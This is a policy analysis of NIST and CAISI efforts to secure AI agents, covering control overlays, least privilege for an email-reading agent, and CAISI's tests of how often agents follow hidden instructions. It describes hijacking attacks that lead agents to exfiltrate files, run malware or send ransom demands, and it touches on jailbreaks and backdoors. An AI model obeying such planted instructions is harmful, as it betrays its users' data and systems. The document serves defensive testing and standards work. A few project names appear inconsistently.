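NIST's first large addition for generative AI was SP 800-218A, published in July 2024 under President Biden's October 2023 executive order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST kept the document. It builds on the Secure Software Development Framework, a general list of good practices for software makers that already included protecting source code from tampering. SP 800-218A extends that protection to model weights and training data, and adds a new practice for AI developers, checking the integrity of data before training on it.

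SP 800-218A mostly covers how a developer makes a model. A company that buys an email assistant can ask whether the vendor follows it, but the document gives little guidance on which files the assistant should be able to open.

AI 100-2, the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, gives defenders common names for those attacks. "Poisoning" means corrupting the data or the model during training, and "evasion" means altering an input so that a trained model produces a wrong output. The taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage when they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Each attack has an identifier that other documents can cite. NIST completed one edition in January 2024. The publication list in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) gives 24 March 2025 as the date of the next.

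A draft of the next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), came out on 9 November 2026 under the new number SP 2400-102, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December. According to NIST's bulletin announcing it (NIST, 2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on agents and indexes them separately. General security staff and AI testers, who need the same vocabulary, are writing it together. Its five authors include Apostol Vassilev, who presented NIST's work on adversarial machine learning at the January workshop, Maia Hamin, who presented CAISI's, and Xander Davies of Britain's AI Security Institute.

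### The Cyber AI Profile

A profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to one setting. NIST made profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications before it started on AI. It published the preliminary draft of the AI profile, NIST IR 8596, in December 2025. Katerina Megas and Barbara Cuthill of NIST's Applied Cybersecurity Division lead the project, and their co-authors come from MITRE, which also helps run the CVE programme. None of the credited authors is from CAISI.

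The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) has three "focus areas". "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI in its defences, and "Thwart" covers protecting against attackers who use AI. A table for each of the framework's six functions lists the outcomes to achieve, with a proposed priority from 1 to 3 and some points to consider for each focus area. A water company with no AI of its own could read only the "Thwart" column to see which parts of its existing security programme to strengthen first.

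The profile covers AI in the broadest sense and deliberately does not define it. Its examples include search engines, expert systems and programs that schedule work, as well as language models and agents. This makes the document less likely to go out of date, but also limits how much the owner of any one system can learn from it. NIST reported that participants at the January 2026 workshop wanted more use cases and more examples involving agents, but also wanted guidelines that were not too specific, because the technology was changing so quickly.

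NIST published a concept paper for the profile in February 2025, held a workshop that April and ran three working sessions in August and September. The preliminary draft and the January 2026 workshop drew more than 1,400 comments, and three more working sessions followed in April and May. That May, Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's Security Engineering and Risk Management Group, told a conference that she expected the profile "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines*.

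NIST did not publish a new draft of the profile that summer. In August it published a summary of the January workshop, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026). In mid-November the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The preliminary draft, by then almost a year old, was still the newest version, and NIST had to publish a full public draft before it could finish the profile.

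### The control overlays

The Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) are more detailed than the profile. The profile can mark access control as a high priority for an organisation's AI systems, while an overlay would specify which controls to use and how to apply them to a particular kind of system. Pillitteri's group leads the project.

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* announced the plan in August 2025. The concept paper proposed overlays for five use cases:

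- generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model
- predictive AI, such as a program that screens loan applications
- a single AI agent
- several agents working together
- the developers of AI systems

One of the concept paper's examples, as ExecutiveGov reported, was an agent that works as an office assistant and creates calendar entries.

The most detailed text so far is an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) issued for the January workshop. It covers a program that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants. For each program, NIST takes attacks from the AI 100-2 taxonomy and looks in the catalogue for controls that would help against them. It assumes the organisation has already applied the moderate baseline, and concentrates on what AI changes or adds.

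The outline gives sample entries for 11 controls. Five are already in the moderate baseline, and the other six would be new to an organisation that had applied only that baseline. NIST left the wording of the requirements unchanged. It added explanation to all 11 and filled in one blank by recommending vulnerability scans at deployment, after significant changes to the model, and otherwise at intervals that depend on risk. The outline then lists nearly 50 more candidates, ranging from tracing where components come from to automatic voltage controls for electrical equipment. This is a cautious way to extend a catalogue, but the drafters asked readers to propose new controls, so the finished overlays may go further.

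CAISI has a supporting role. Pillitteri told Nextgov/FCW that her team and CAISI had started developing the overlays together. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* also lists AI 800-1, CAISI's draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models, as source material for the developers' overlay, alongside SP 800-218A. CAISI is especially well placed to help with the agent overlays because its staff test how easily agents can be hijacked.

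The overlays are late. In 2025 NIST hoped to publish the first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began that October. In its January outline, NIST moved the date to the third quarter, ending in June 2026. In May Pillitteri said the predictive overlay should arrive in the summer and the agent overlay in late summer or early autumn. At the start of December 2026, the January outline was still the newest document on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The latest news on the page was that NIST had renamed the project COSIS to comply with the order on the term "super intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

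NIST has changed its general standards faster than this. In June 2025 President Trump ordered it to add guidance on software updates to SP 800-53, and NIST released the revised catalogue that August. Unlike the overlays, that revision had a legal deadline and a narrow subject. The overlays' drafters must also settle questions about AI that practitioners still disagree on.

### Least privilege for an agent that reads and sends email

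The least-privilege control, AC-6, shows what the agent overlay would have to add. It requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access "necessary to accomplish assigned organizational tasks". Enhancements in the moderate baseline also require the organisation to review powerful permissions regularly and log their use.

This is fairly easy to apply to an ordinary payroll program. The program reads salary records, calculates payments and sends a file to the bank. An administrator can give it an account that permits only those three things. An assessor can compare the account's permissions with the program's documented functions, then test the control by making the program try to open the mail server. The program does the same job every month, so the permissions it needs hardly change.

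Suppose an employee in the same payroll office has an AI agent that reads her mail, finds the documents people ask for, and replies. The agent needs access to her inbox, permission to send mail, and access to the payroll files, because colleagues ask about them. An assessor who considered these permissions one at a time could approve them all, and the agent would comply with AC-6. An outsider's email with a hidden instruction could still make the agent send the payroll files to a stranger.

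Least privilege limits what an AI agent can do, but it does not restrict whose instructions the agent follows within those limits. That is usually reasonable for ordinary software, because the program's code determines how it uses its access. But an AI agent decides what to do partly based on text that strangers have written.

The AC-6 entry in NIST's January outline helps with part of this. It applies least privilege to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests giving automated services their own accounts with access to specific data only. But the entry is for predictive AI, such as a program that predicts machine failures, which doesn't answer mail from strangers as an agent might. The attacks it cites corrupt a model or its training data. NIST is working separately on agent identity.

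NIST has not yet published its agent overlay, so its wording for this case is unknown. A useful entry would probably need to cover at least these points.

The agent should have an identity separate from the employee's. If it logs in as her, it can reach everything she can, and the log will not show which of them sent a message. A separate account lets an administrator give the agent less access than she has and switch it off without locking her out.

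Permissions should depend on the task. An agent answering a question about holiday pay needs the holiday policy and the message containing the question, but not last year's salaries. The overlay could require the software around the agent to grant access for one task and withdraw it when the task ends. This is harder than setting up a payroll account once, because something has to work out what access each task needs, and the language model shouldn't decide that alone.

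An agent should also lose some permissions after it reads material from outside. After opening a stranger's email, for instance, it could still draft replies, but a person would have to approve any message with an attachment or a new recipient. CAISI's slides at the January workshop cited a similar idea from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two". It uses the same three properties as Willison's rule of thumb (access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and a way to send information out), except that the third also includes the power to change things. Under Meta's rule, an agent working without human supervision should have no more than two of these properties, and the payroll agent has all three.

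Ordinary software outside the model must enforce these limits, because a hidden instruction may override anything the owner tells the model. A mail server set to block unapproved attachments will block them no matter what the model has read. Here the overlay would need to combine AC-6 with other controls, such as AC-4, which governs where information may flow.

An assessor could then test the arrangement by sending the agent an email with a hidden instruction. The system passes if the mail server stops the file from being sent, even if the model follows the instruction and tries to send it. The assessor would need to understand how agents work, but could record the result in the usual way.

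Under these limits, an employee who has to approve 40 messages a day will be tempted to approve them without reading them, and an agent that has to ask about everything saves her little time. An overlay can leave a blank for the organisation to specify which messages need approval, as the catalogue often does, but the organisation can choose sensibly only if it knows how likely the model is to follow a hidden instruction.

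### An acceptable rate of hijacking

No control in the catalogue limits how often an agent may follow an attacker's hidden instructions. The closest is SA-15(1), an enhancement on quality metrics, which requires a developer to define quality measures and provide evidence of meeting them. NIST's outline says that organisations should not deploy a model that fails to meet the metrics they have set. An agency could therefore include a maximum hijacking rate, such as 1%, among these metrics. But the catalogue gives no method for measuring that rate, so two vendors' figures of 1% may not be comparable.

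Even a low success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each malicious email has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At a rate of 0.1%, it is still about 10%. An attacker can also learn which wording works best and send more of it, so the real success rate may be higher than the average measured in a test.

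Demonstrating a low attack success rate takes many trials. A tester would need about 300 attempts with no successes to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. Either result would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

A workable requirement would have to specify the attacks to use, the number of attempts, whether testers may adapt their attacks to the defences, and whether they are testing the model alone or the whole agent, with its filters and restrictions. It would also need a rule for repeating the test, because the vendor of a hosted assistant may replace the model at any time.

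The acceptable hijacking rate for an agent depends on its permissions. A company might accept a rate of one in 100 for an agent that can only write drafts, because the worst result is a bad draft that somebody deletes. It might reject a rate of one in 10,000 for an agent that can send payroll files by itself. Whoever writes the requirement therefore needs to understand both access control and model testing.

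Participants at NIST's January workshop said they had difficulty testing AI systems, and they discussed whether performance metrics, benchmarks and certification could help. CAISI already runs the kind of hijacking tests that a testing requirement would need. It would make sense for CAISI to define the test and for Pillitteri's group to write the control that refers to it.

### What organisations can reuse and what the catalogue assumes

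The main practical advantage of NIST's approach is that organisations can keep their existing procedures. Many have applied SP 800-53 controls for years and already have trained staff, assessors and forms. The federal programme that approves cloud services also uses these controls, so a company selling an AI assistant to agencies may already have evidence on its access controls and logs. If NIST adds a few paragraphs on agents, an assessor can check compliance with them during the next review. A separate AI standard would need its own assessors, and companies would have to work out where it repeated SP 800-53.

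Security staff asked NIST to build on existing frameworks and identify what is new, according to the workshop slides. Chief security officers said they were already busy with daily operations. NIST also argues that the controls for AI systems will "largely be similar" to those for any software. EchoLeak partly supports that view, since ordinary restrictions could have stopped the theft.

Critics answer that the catalogue assumes predictable software with stable boundaries. They could point to two control enhancements that NIST lists as candidates for the predictive overlay. SI-10(3) requires a system to behave in a predictable and documented way when it receives invalid input. A web form can reject a date whose month is 14, but an email that hijacks an agent may be written in ordinary English and in a valid format. SI-10(5) limits inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, so an email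 agent that followed it strictly could not read mail from a new customer.

In its sample entry on unauthorised commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for them "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". That advice is reasonable for the systems the outline covers, but less so for agents. A program can recognise database commands by their fixed grammar, while a request to forward a file reads the same whether it comes from the agent's owner or an attacker. If NIST carried this entry over to the agent overlay unchanged, readers might trust the filter too much.

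Agents also make it harder to define a system's boundary. Before assessing a system, an agency decides which parts it is responsible for. Cloud services had already made this harder, and the catalogue has controls for outside suppliers. An agent may use a model on the vendor's servers, read web pages and call other companies' tools, and this set can change from one task to the next because the agent itself may choose which tool to use.

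NIST's staff accept much of the criticism. Megas and colleagues write that AI's behaviour and vulnerabilities tend to be harder to predict than those of other computer systems, and that some vulnerabilities are inherent to a model or its training data. The workshop organisers asked participants how to handle AI's non-deterministic behaviour, where the same input can produce different results. They also asked whether starting from the moderate baseline might "miss emergent AI risks", and invited alternatives.

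NIST says its process can accommodate these differences. It describes its general risk management method as technology-neutral, so organisations can apply it to any kind of system, and an overlay can modify controls or add new ones. Pillitteri said in May that "it's not a rip and replace" and that organisations should add to the products, designs and skills they have. She also acknowledged that NIST's standards cannot keep pace with AI, and presented the guidance as a basic playbook that vendors could build on.

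In June 2026 NIST (2026) also announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The agency said the proof supports a security model in which organisations continuously monitor and update their AI systems. The existing catalogue already has a control for continuous monitoring, CA-7, but this model fits badly with the habit of treating a control as settled once an assessor has approved it.

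The reply is convincing for the parts of an agent that resemble other software, such as its accounts, logs and network connections, but less so for the language model. Drafters can add a new requirement through a technology-neutral process, but to decide what it should be, someone still has to find out how often hijacking succeeds and which defences reduce it.

AI-focused staff can also use the general standards without waiting for the overlays. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which CAISI helped write, refers to the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes throughout. Work on updating the general standards for AI is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) named updating SP 800-61, the general guide to security incident response, as an area for future work on AI.

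Because NIST is extending several standards at once, an organisation that wants its full advice on an agent may eventually have to consult the framework, the AI profile, the control catalogue, the agent overlay and the taxonomy. Different teams revise these documents at different times. The January outline matches its controls to attack identifiers from the 2025 taxonomy, but NIST has now published a draft of the taxonomy's next edition before issuing any overlays. The overlay team will have to check those references against the new edition.

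## CAISI's tests of models and agents

To write a useful control against agent hijacking, NIST needs measurements of how often hijacking succeeds. CAISI has made these measurements since January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. Its testers need early access to models, the skill to invent new attacks, and time to repeat the tests whenever a model changes. A general cybersecurity agency could hire people to do the same work, but it would also have to persuade developers to share unreleased models. Several developers have already agreed to share theirs with CAISI.

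### What the developers agreed to

The institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were not publicly available.

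Under the agreements, government staff can test a model before its release and assess it again after. If they find a serious problem early, the developer can fix it before anyone depends on the model.

Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed. Testers can use these to measure, for example, how well a model can help someone break into a network. A model with its safeguards in place may refuse, which reveals little about what it could do for someone who got round them. For tests of hijacking, testers need the safeguards in place because they are part of the defence.

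The agreements allow tests in classified settings too, including the kind that the NSA now leads under a June 2026 executive order.

Developers decide how to respond to a bad result. CAISI lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements, but it can't require any. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the administration had not disclosed the agreements' details or any controls it expected to impose based on the results. Outsiders therefore can't check how long before release CAISI receives a model, or whether a company may withhold some versions.

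### The interagency testing group

CAISI cannot employ experts on every danger it tests for. For instance, it may need a physicist from a national laboratory, with clearance to know the right answer, to judge whether a model's answer about nuclear material is accurate. The institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs, in November 2024 to bring in such experts.

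According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's founding members included the Defense Department, with the NSA and the department's own AI office; the Energy Department, with ten of its laboratories; Homeland Security, with CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The members jointly develop test methods and assess risks, and they run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

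TRAINS lets CISA contribute its knowledge of infrastructure and real intrusions without building a laboratory for AI models. It also connects cybersecurity agencies with AI institutes, which the procedures for reporting flaws like EchoLeak do not. It is less clear how much testing the other agencies do. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* described TRAINS as the group that would evaluate the models, while CAISI's announcement said only that evaluators from across government "may participate" and regularly give feedback through TRAINS.

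### How often an agent followed hidden instructions

The January 2025 tests used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now long out of date. Buyers cannot use its scores to judge current products, but the experiment still shows how such tests can mislead.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the testers started with AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. The framework simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent reads material containing an attacker's instructions while doing it. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. In AgentDojo's own results, this version of Claude had ranked among the models that best resisted such attacks.

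CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the framework and adding new goals for attackers. In the new scenarios, an attacker tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out a user's files in bulk, or email a fraudulent link to everyone the user was due to meet. The testers frequently got the agent to do each of these.

They then worked with red-teamers from Britain's AI Security Institute to write attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and measured them on other tasks they had set aside, so that a high score would not come from fitting an attack to the test tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81%. The new attacks also worked well in the other three settings, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the victim's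 system.

Both measurements used the same model. A vendor that had tested it only with the known attacks could truthfully have advertised a rate of 11%.

CAISI also looked at five of the attackers' tasks separately. The mildest was sending a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The success rate averaged 57% but differed greatly between tasks, and the harmless email counted as much toward the average as the ransom task. Running a malicious program was likely to succeed and dangerous, because it could give the attacker access to the user's computer.

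The testers then tried each attack 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, the final rate would have been practically 100%, because all 25 attempts would have failed less than once in a billion cases (0.43^25). Some attacks must therefore have failed consistently while others succeeded easily. Testers have to run repeated trials to measure the effect of persistence, because they cannot calculate it from the success rate of single attempts.

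About a year later CAISI helped analyse a much larger exercise, a public competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but because each model faced about 19,000 attempts on average, the differences between models are more informative. Attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always safer.

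Attacks that beat the most resistant models were also particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. Testers could save a good deal of work by keeping a collection of attacks that had beaten the most resistant models and using it to screen new products, before deciding which products needed attacks designed specifically for them.

### Comparisons of Chinese and American models

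The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other agencies.

Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away users' login details. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a model's safety training. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests,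 compared with 8% for the American models.

The two jailbreaking rates are more useful to a buyer than the hijacking ratio. A twelvefold ratio could mean 6% compared with 0.5%, or 96% compared with 8%, and these would call for very different precautions. A company that builds an agent on R1-0528 can also add filters and restrict what the agent may do, so its rate may differ from CAISI's.

CAISI's later comparisons mainly measured the models' capabilities. In November 2025 CAISI found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. In May 2026 CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

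To estimate that gap, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, with models in place of students and benchmark tasks in place of exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI fitted these values to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted them to a scale on which 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5's predicted chance is therefore about 93%.

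DeepSeek's own figures had suggested a smaller gap. On the benchmarks the company chose, V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI included tests with unpublished questions, and V4 did worse on those. Developers may train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and a tester with private questions can check for that. Hijacking tests have the same problem, since a developer can train a model to resist every published attack and still leave it vulnerable to a new one.

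The latest public comparison, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), came out in July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On one benchmark, the models had to develop attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average.

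The testers also had the models carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberately planted way through. The result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly protected networks once somebody gives it initial access, but it is weaker evidence about well-defended networks.

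These figures could mislead readers about which models help criminals most. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which are on in the public versions, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, even though it is less capable.

The two 2026 evaluations measured how well models could attack other systems, along with abilities such as programming and mathematics, but neither tested how well agents resist hijacking. An organisation choosing a model for an email agent in December 2026 would have to rely on older comparisons or pay for its own.

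### From a measurement to a guideline

CAISI published its improvements to AgentDojo so that others could repeat and extend the tests. In January 2026, NIST cited CAISI's hijacking research in a notice asking the public how to secure AI agents (Federal Register, 2026). The notice mentions familiar defences, such as least privilege, and newer ones, such as an "instruction hierarchy", in which a model is trained to prioritise its owner's instructions over text it reads.

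Before recommending one of the newer defences, CAISI would need to test agents with and without it against the same attacks, and then write new attacks aimed at the defence. If the defence still substantially reduced hijacking across several models, a guideline could explain when to use it and how much of an agent's useful work it prevents. After public comment, NIST's cybersecurity staff could refer to the guideline in a control. Each stage takes time, and the models may change before the process ends.

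Guidance on testing is easier to write because it can come almost directly from the 2025 experiment. Testers should write attacks for the particular system, report each kind of harm separately, and try each attack many times. CAISI learned this by testing a model that is now obsolete, but the advice should still be useful after several more models become obsolete.

A single attack success rate would make a poor standard because it can rank two products in the wrong order. Suppose one vendor reports that attackers hijacked its agent 2% of the time, and a competitor reports 10%. The first vendor tried each attack from a list of old public attacks once, with a mail filter running. The second hired skilled people to break its agent, gave them 25 attempts at each attack and switched the filter off. The second agent could well be safer, but a buyer who compared the percentages would choose the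 first.

The software around a model affects its scores even in CAISI's ordinary capability tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used set of programming tasks, CAISI's scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. CAISI says this is probably due to differences in the instructions given to the model, the software that runs it as an agent, and the amount of text it may process. Testers' results will probably differ at least as much on hijacking, where the attacks also vary, as on programming tasks with checkable answers.

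A standard should therefore require vendors to publish the test conditions along with the result. It should also specify who writes new attacks and keeps them secret until the test. CAISI is a reasonable candidate because it already keeps private benchmarks and will receive the attack strategies from the Gray Swan competition.

### A small budget

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and argued that this was too little for its tasks. CAISI has also lost staff, ABC News reported in November.

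Many of CAISI's supporters want it to be much larger. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored a bill in June 2026 that would authorise $20 million a year, then called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the larger sum. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed an expanded "CAISI+" costing $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up, much of it for secure computing facilities.

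CAISI can argue that it doesn't need to do everything itself. Gray Swan's competition supplied far more attempts than a small staff could have made, and the British institute's red-teamers helped write the attacks that raised the success rate to 81%. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (October 2026) reported that Scale AI had released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

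Working with partners works well for collecting attacks and building benchmarks. CAISI still needs enough experts of its own to check its partners' work, particularly when a partner also sells services to the developers whose models it tests. Partners are also less useful for testing unreleased models, because a developer may be willing to show those to the government but not to another company.

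### Companies that can say no

A developer that dislikes CAISI's findings could stop supplying models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the two companies would not let Britain's AI Security Institute test new models. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The British institute has a much larger budget than CAISI, so a larger budget alone does not guarantee access.

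Companies that cooperate with CAISI get free testing by people with access to classified knowledge, and a good result may help them sell to the government. ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But the incentives to cooperate are weakest when a company expects a bad result or is in a hurry to release a model, which is when an outside test would be most valuable.

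CAISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It ran DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud computers and set the conditions itself. CAISI and the British institute tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public, and they could run only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI is therefore more independent when it tests downloadable models, many of them Chinese, than when it tests the strongest American ones.

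Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported on 6 December that leading AI companies had agreed to another voluntary check: they would hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. A company that pays its own auditor might see less need for CAISI. But the auditors will need tests with comparable results, and CAISI could write them. That would give CAISI some influence even over companies that refused to share a model.

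### Testing and promoting American AI

CAISI is supposed to measure AI models impartially and also to help American AI succeed. The conflict between these goals was plain when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation by saying it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A foreign buyer could reasonably wonder whether CAISI would have published a result that favoured DeepSeek.

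CAISI has since published some results favorable to Chinese models. Its V4 evaluation found that DeepSeek's model cost less to use than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The British institute's part in the Kimi K3 tests is a further check, since Britain has less interest in promoting American companies. These precautions make it unlikely that the scores were deliberately distorted, though officials can still choose which models to examine and which results to release.

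CAISI has been weakest at publishing its work. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, responded in a letter to the White House, *CAISI Letter* (2026), which praised the centre's public comparisons with Chinese models and its research on those models' vulnerabilities. Senator Budd's office (2026) highlighted his request that the government let CAISI publish its research where possible. The pause was not total, since the Kimi K3 assessment appeared about three weeks later, but that assessment concerned a Chinese model.

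Some critics fear that officials close to the president could alter or soften findings to please the industry. Others told the Associated Press that a closer relationship with the White House might bring CAISI more attention and money, but more attention would not guarantee influence over decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* examined the Commerce Department's decision, made while Chris Fall ran the centre, to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little effect on the decision, which the president's advisers and several business leaders were fighting over.

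## The 2026 consultation on AI agent security and the case for a split

In January 2026, a year after its first hijacking tests, CAISI asked the public how to secure AI agents. The replies contain much of the evidence for and against dividing the work between cybersecurity agencies and AI institutes.

### What CAISI asked and who replied

CAISI set out its questions in NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) and gave people until 9 March to answer. The questions fell into five groups: threats to agents, practices that reduce them, ways to assess an agent's security, ways to limit and monitor the places where agents act, and wider matters such as research priorities. CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for anyone short of time, including which threats to agents differ from those facing traditional software, and which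 existing cybersecurity guidelines apply to agents and where they might not fit.

CAISI limited its request to three risks that come from the model. An attacker may feed the model hostile data to hijack the agent or corrupt the model's training. Somebody may have put a backdoor in the model. Or a model that nobody has tampered with may still do damage, for instance by following the wording of its instructions in a way its owner never intended. CAISI acknowledged that agents also share some risks with other software, such as flaws in login systems, but it set those aside, along with the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks.

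Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) reviewed the replies to the consultation for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. They counted over 80 substantive comments from AI developers, banks, defence contractors, security companies, trade associations and universities. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology took this view. Respondents generally ranked hijacking as the main threat, and several wanted at least one fixed rule, enforced outside the model, that the model's output cannot override.

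In May, CAISI published its own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement among respondents that agents face novel threats, that worries about security discourage people from adopting them, and that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. Respondents wanted the government to explain how to apply those principles, promote standards and help organisations share information.

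This agreement is useful evidence of what industry would accept, but weaker evidence of what would work, because the respondents chose to take part and some sell the remedies they recommended. Okta, for example, urged NIST to treat agents as "first-class digital identities". That may well be good advice, but Okta sells identity software and would profit if NIST followed it.

### The standards initiative and the identity paper

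CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, before the comments were due. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists the initiative's three parts: helping industry develop agent standards and lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols for agents, and advancing research on agent security and identity. In the first two, CAISI mostly helps others write standards.

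Many developers prefer it that way. In its reply, Anthropic (2026) cited the Model Context Protocol, which it created in late 2024 to connect AI systems to outside tools and later donated to the Linux Foundation. Companies adopted the protocol within months, and Anthropic argued that no formal standards process could have moved as fast. Speed is an advantage, but a company also benefits when others build on its design. Wallsten and Oh Lam warned that if NIST chose one approach to agent identity, whoever invented that approach could gain a lasting advantage.

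Also in February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The NCCoE belongs to the cybersecurity side of NIST and builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products. Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked how an organisation should recognise an agent, decide what it may do, record its actions and connect them to a responsible person. They proposed starting with existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password, and SPIFFE, which gives a running program a cryptographic identity that other programs can check.

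The proposed project would cover agents that organisations use for office work, security and software development. It would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, at least at first. This makes the project manageable, because a company can control its own agents' accounts, but it postpones the harder problem of how a shop or bank should deal with a stranger's agent.

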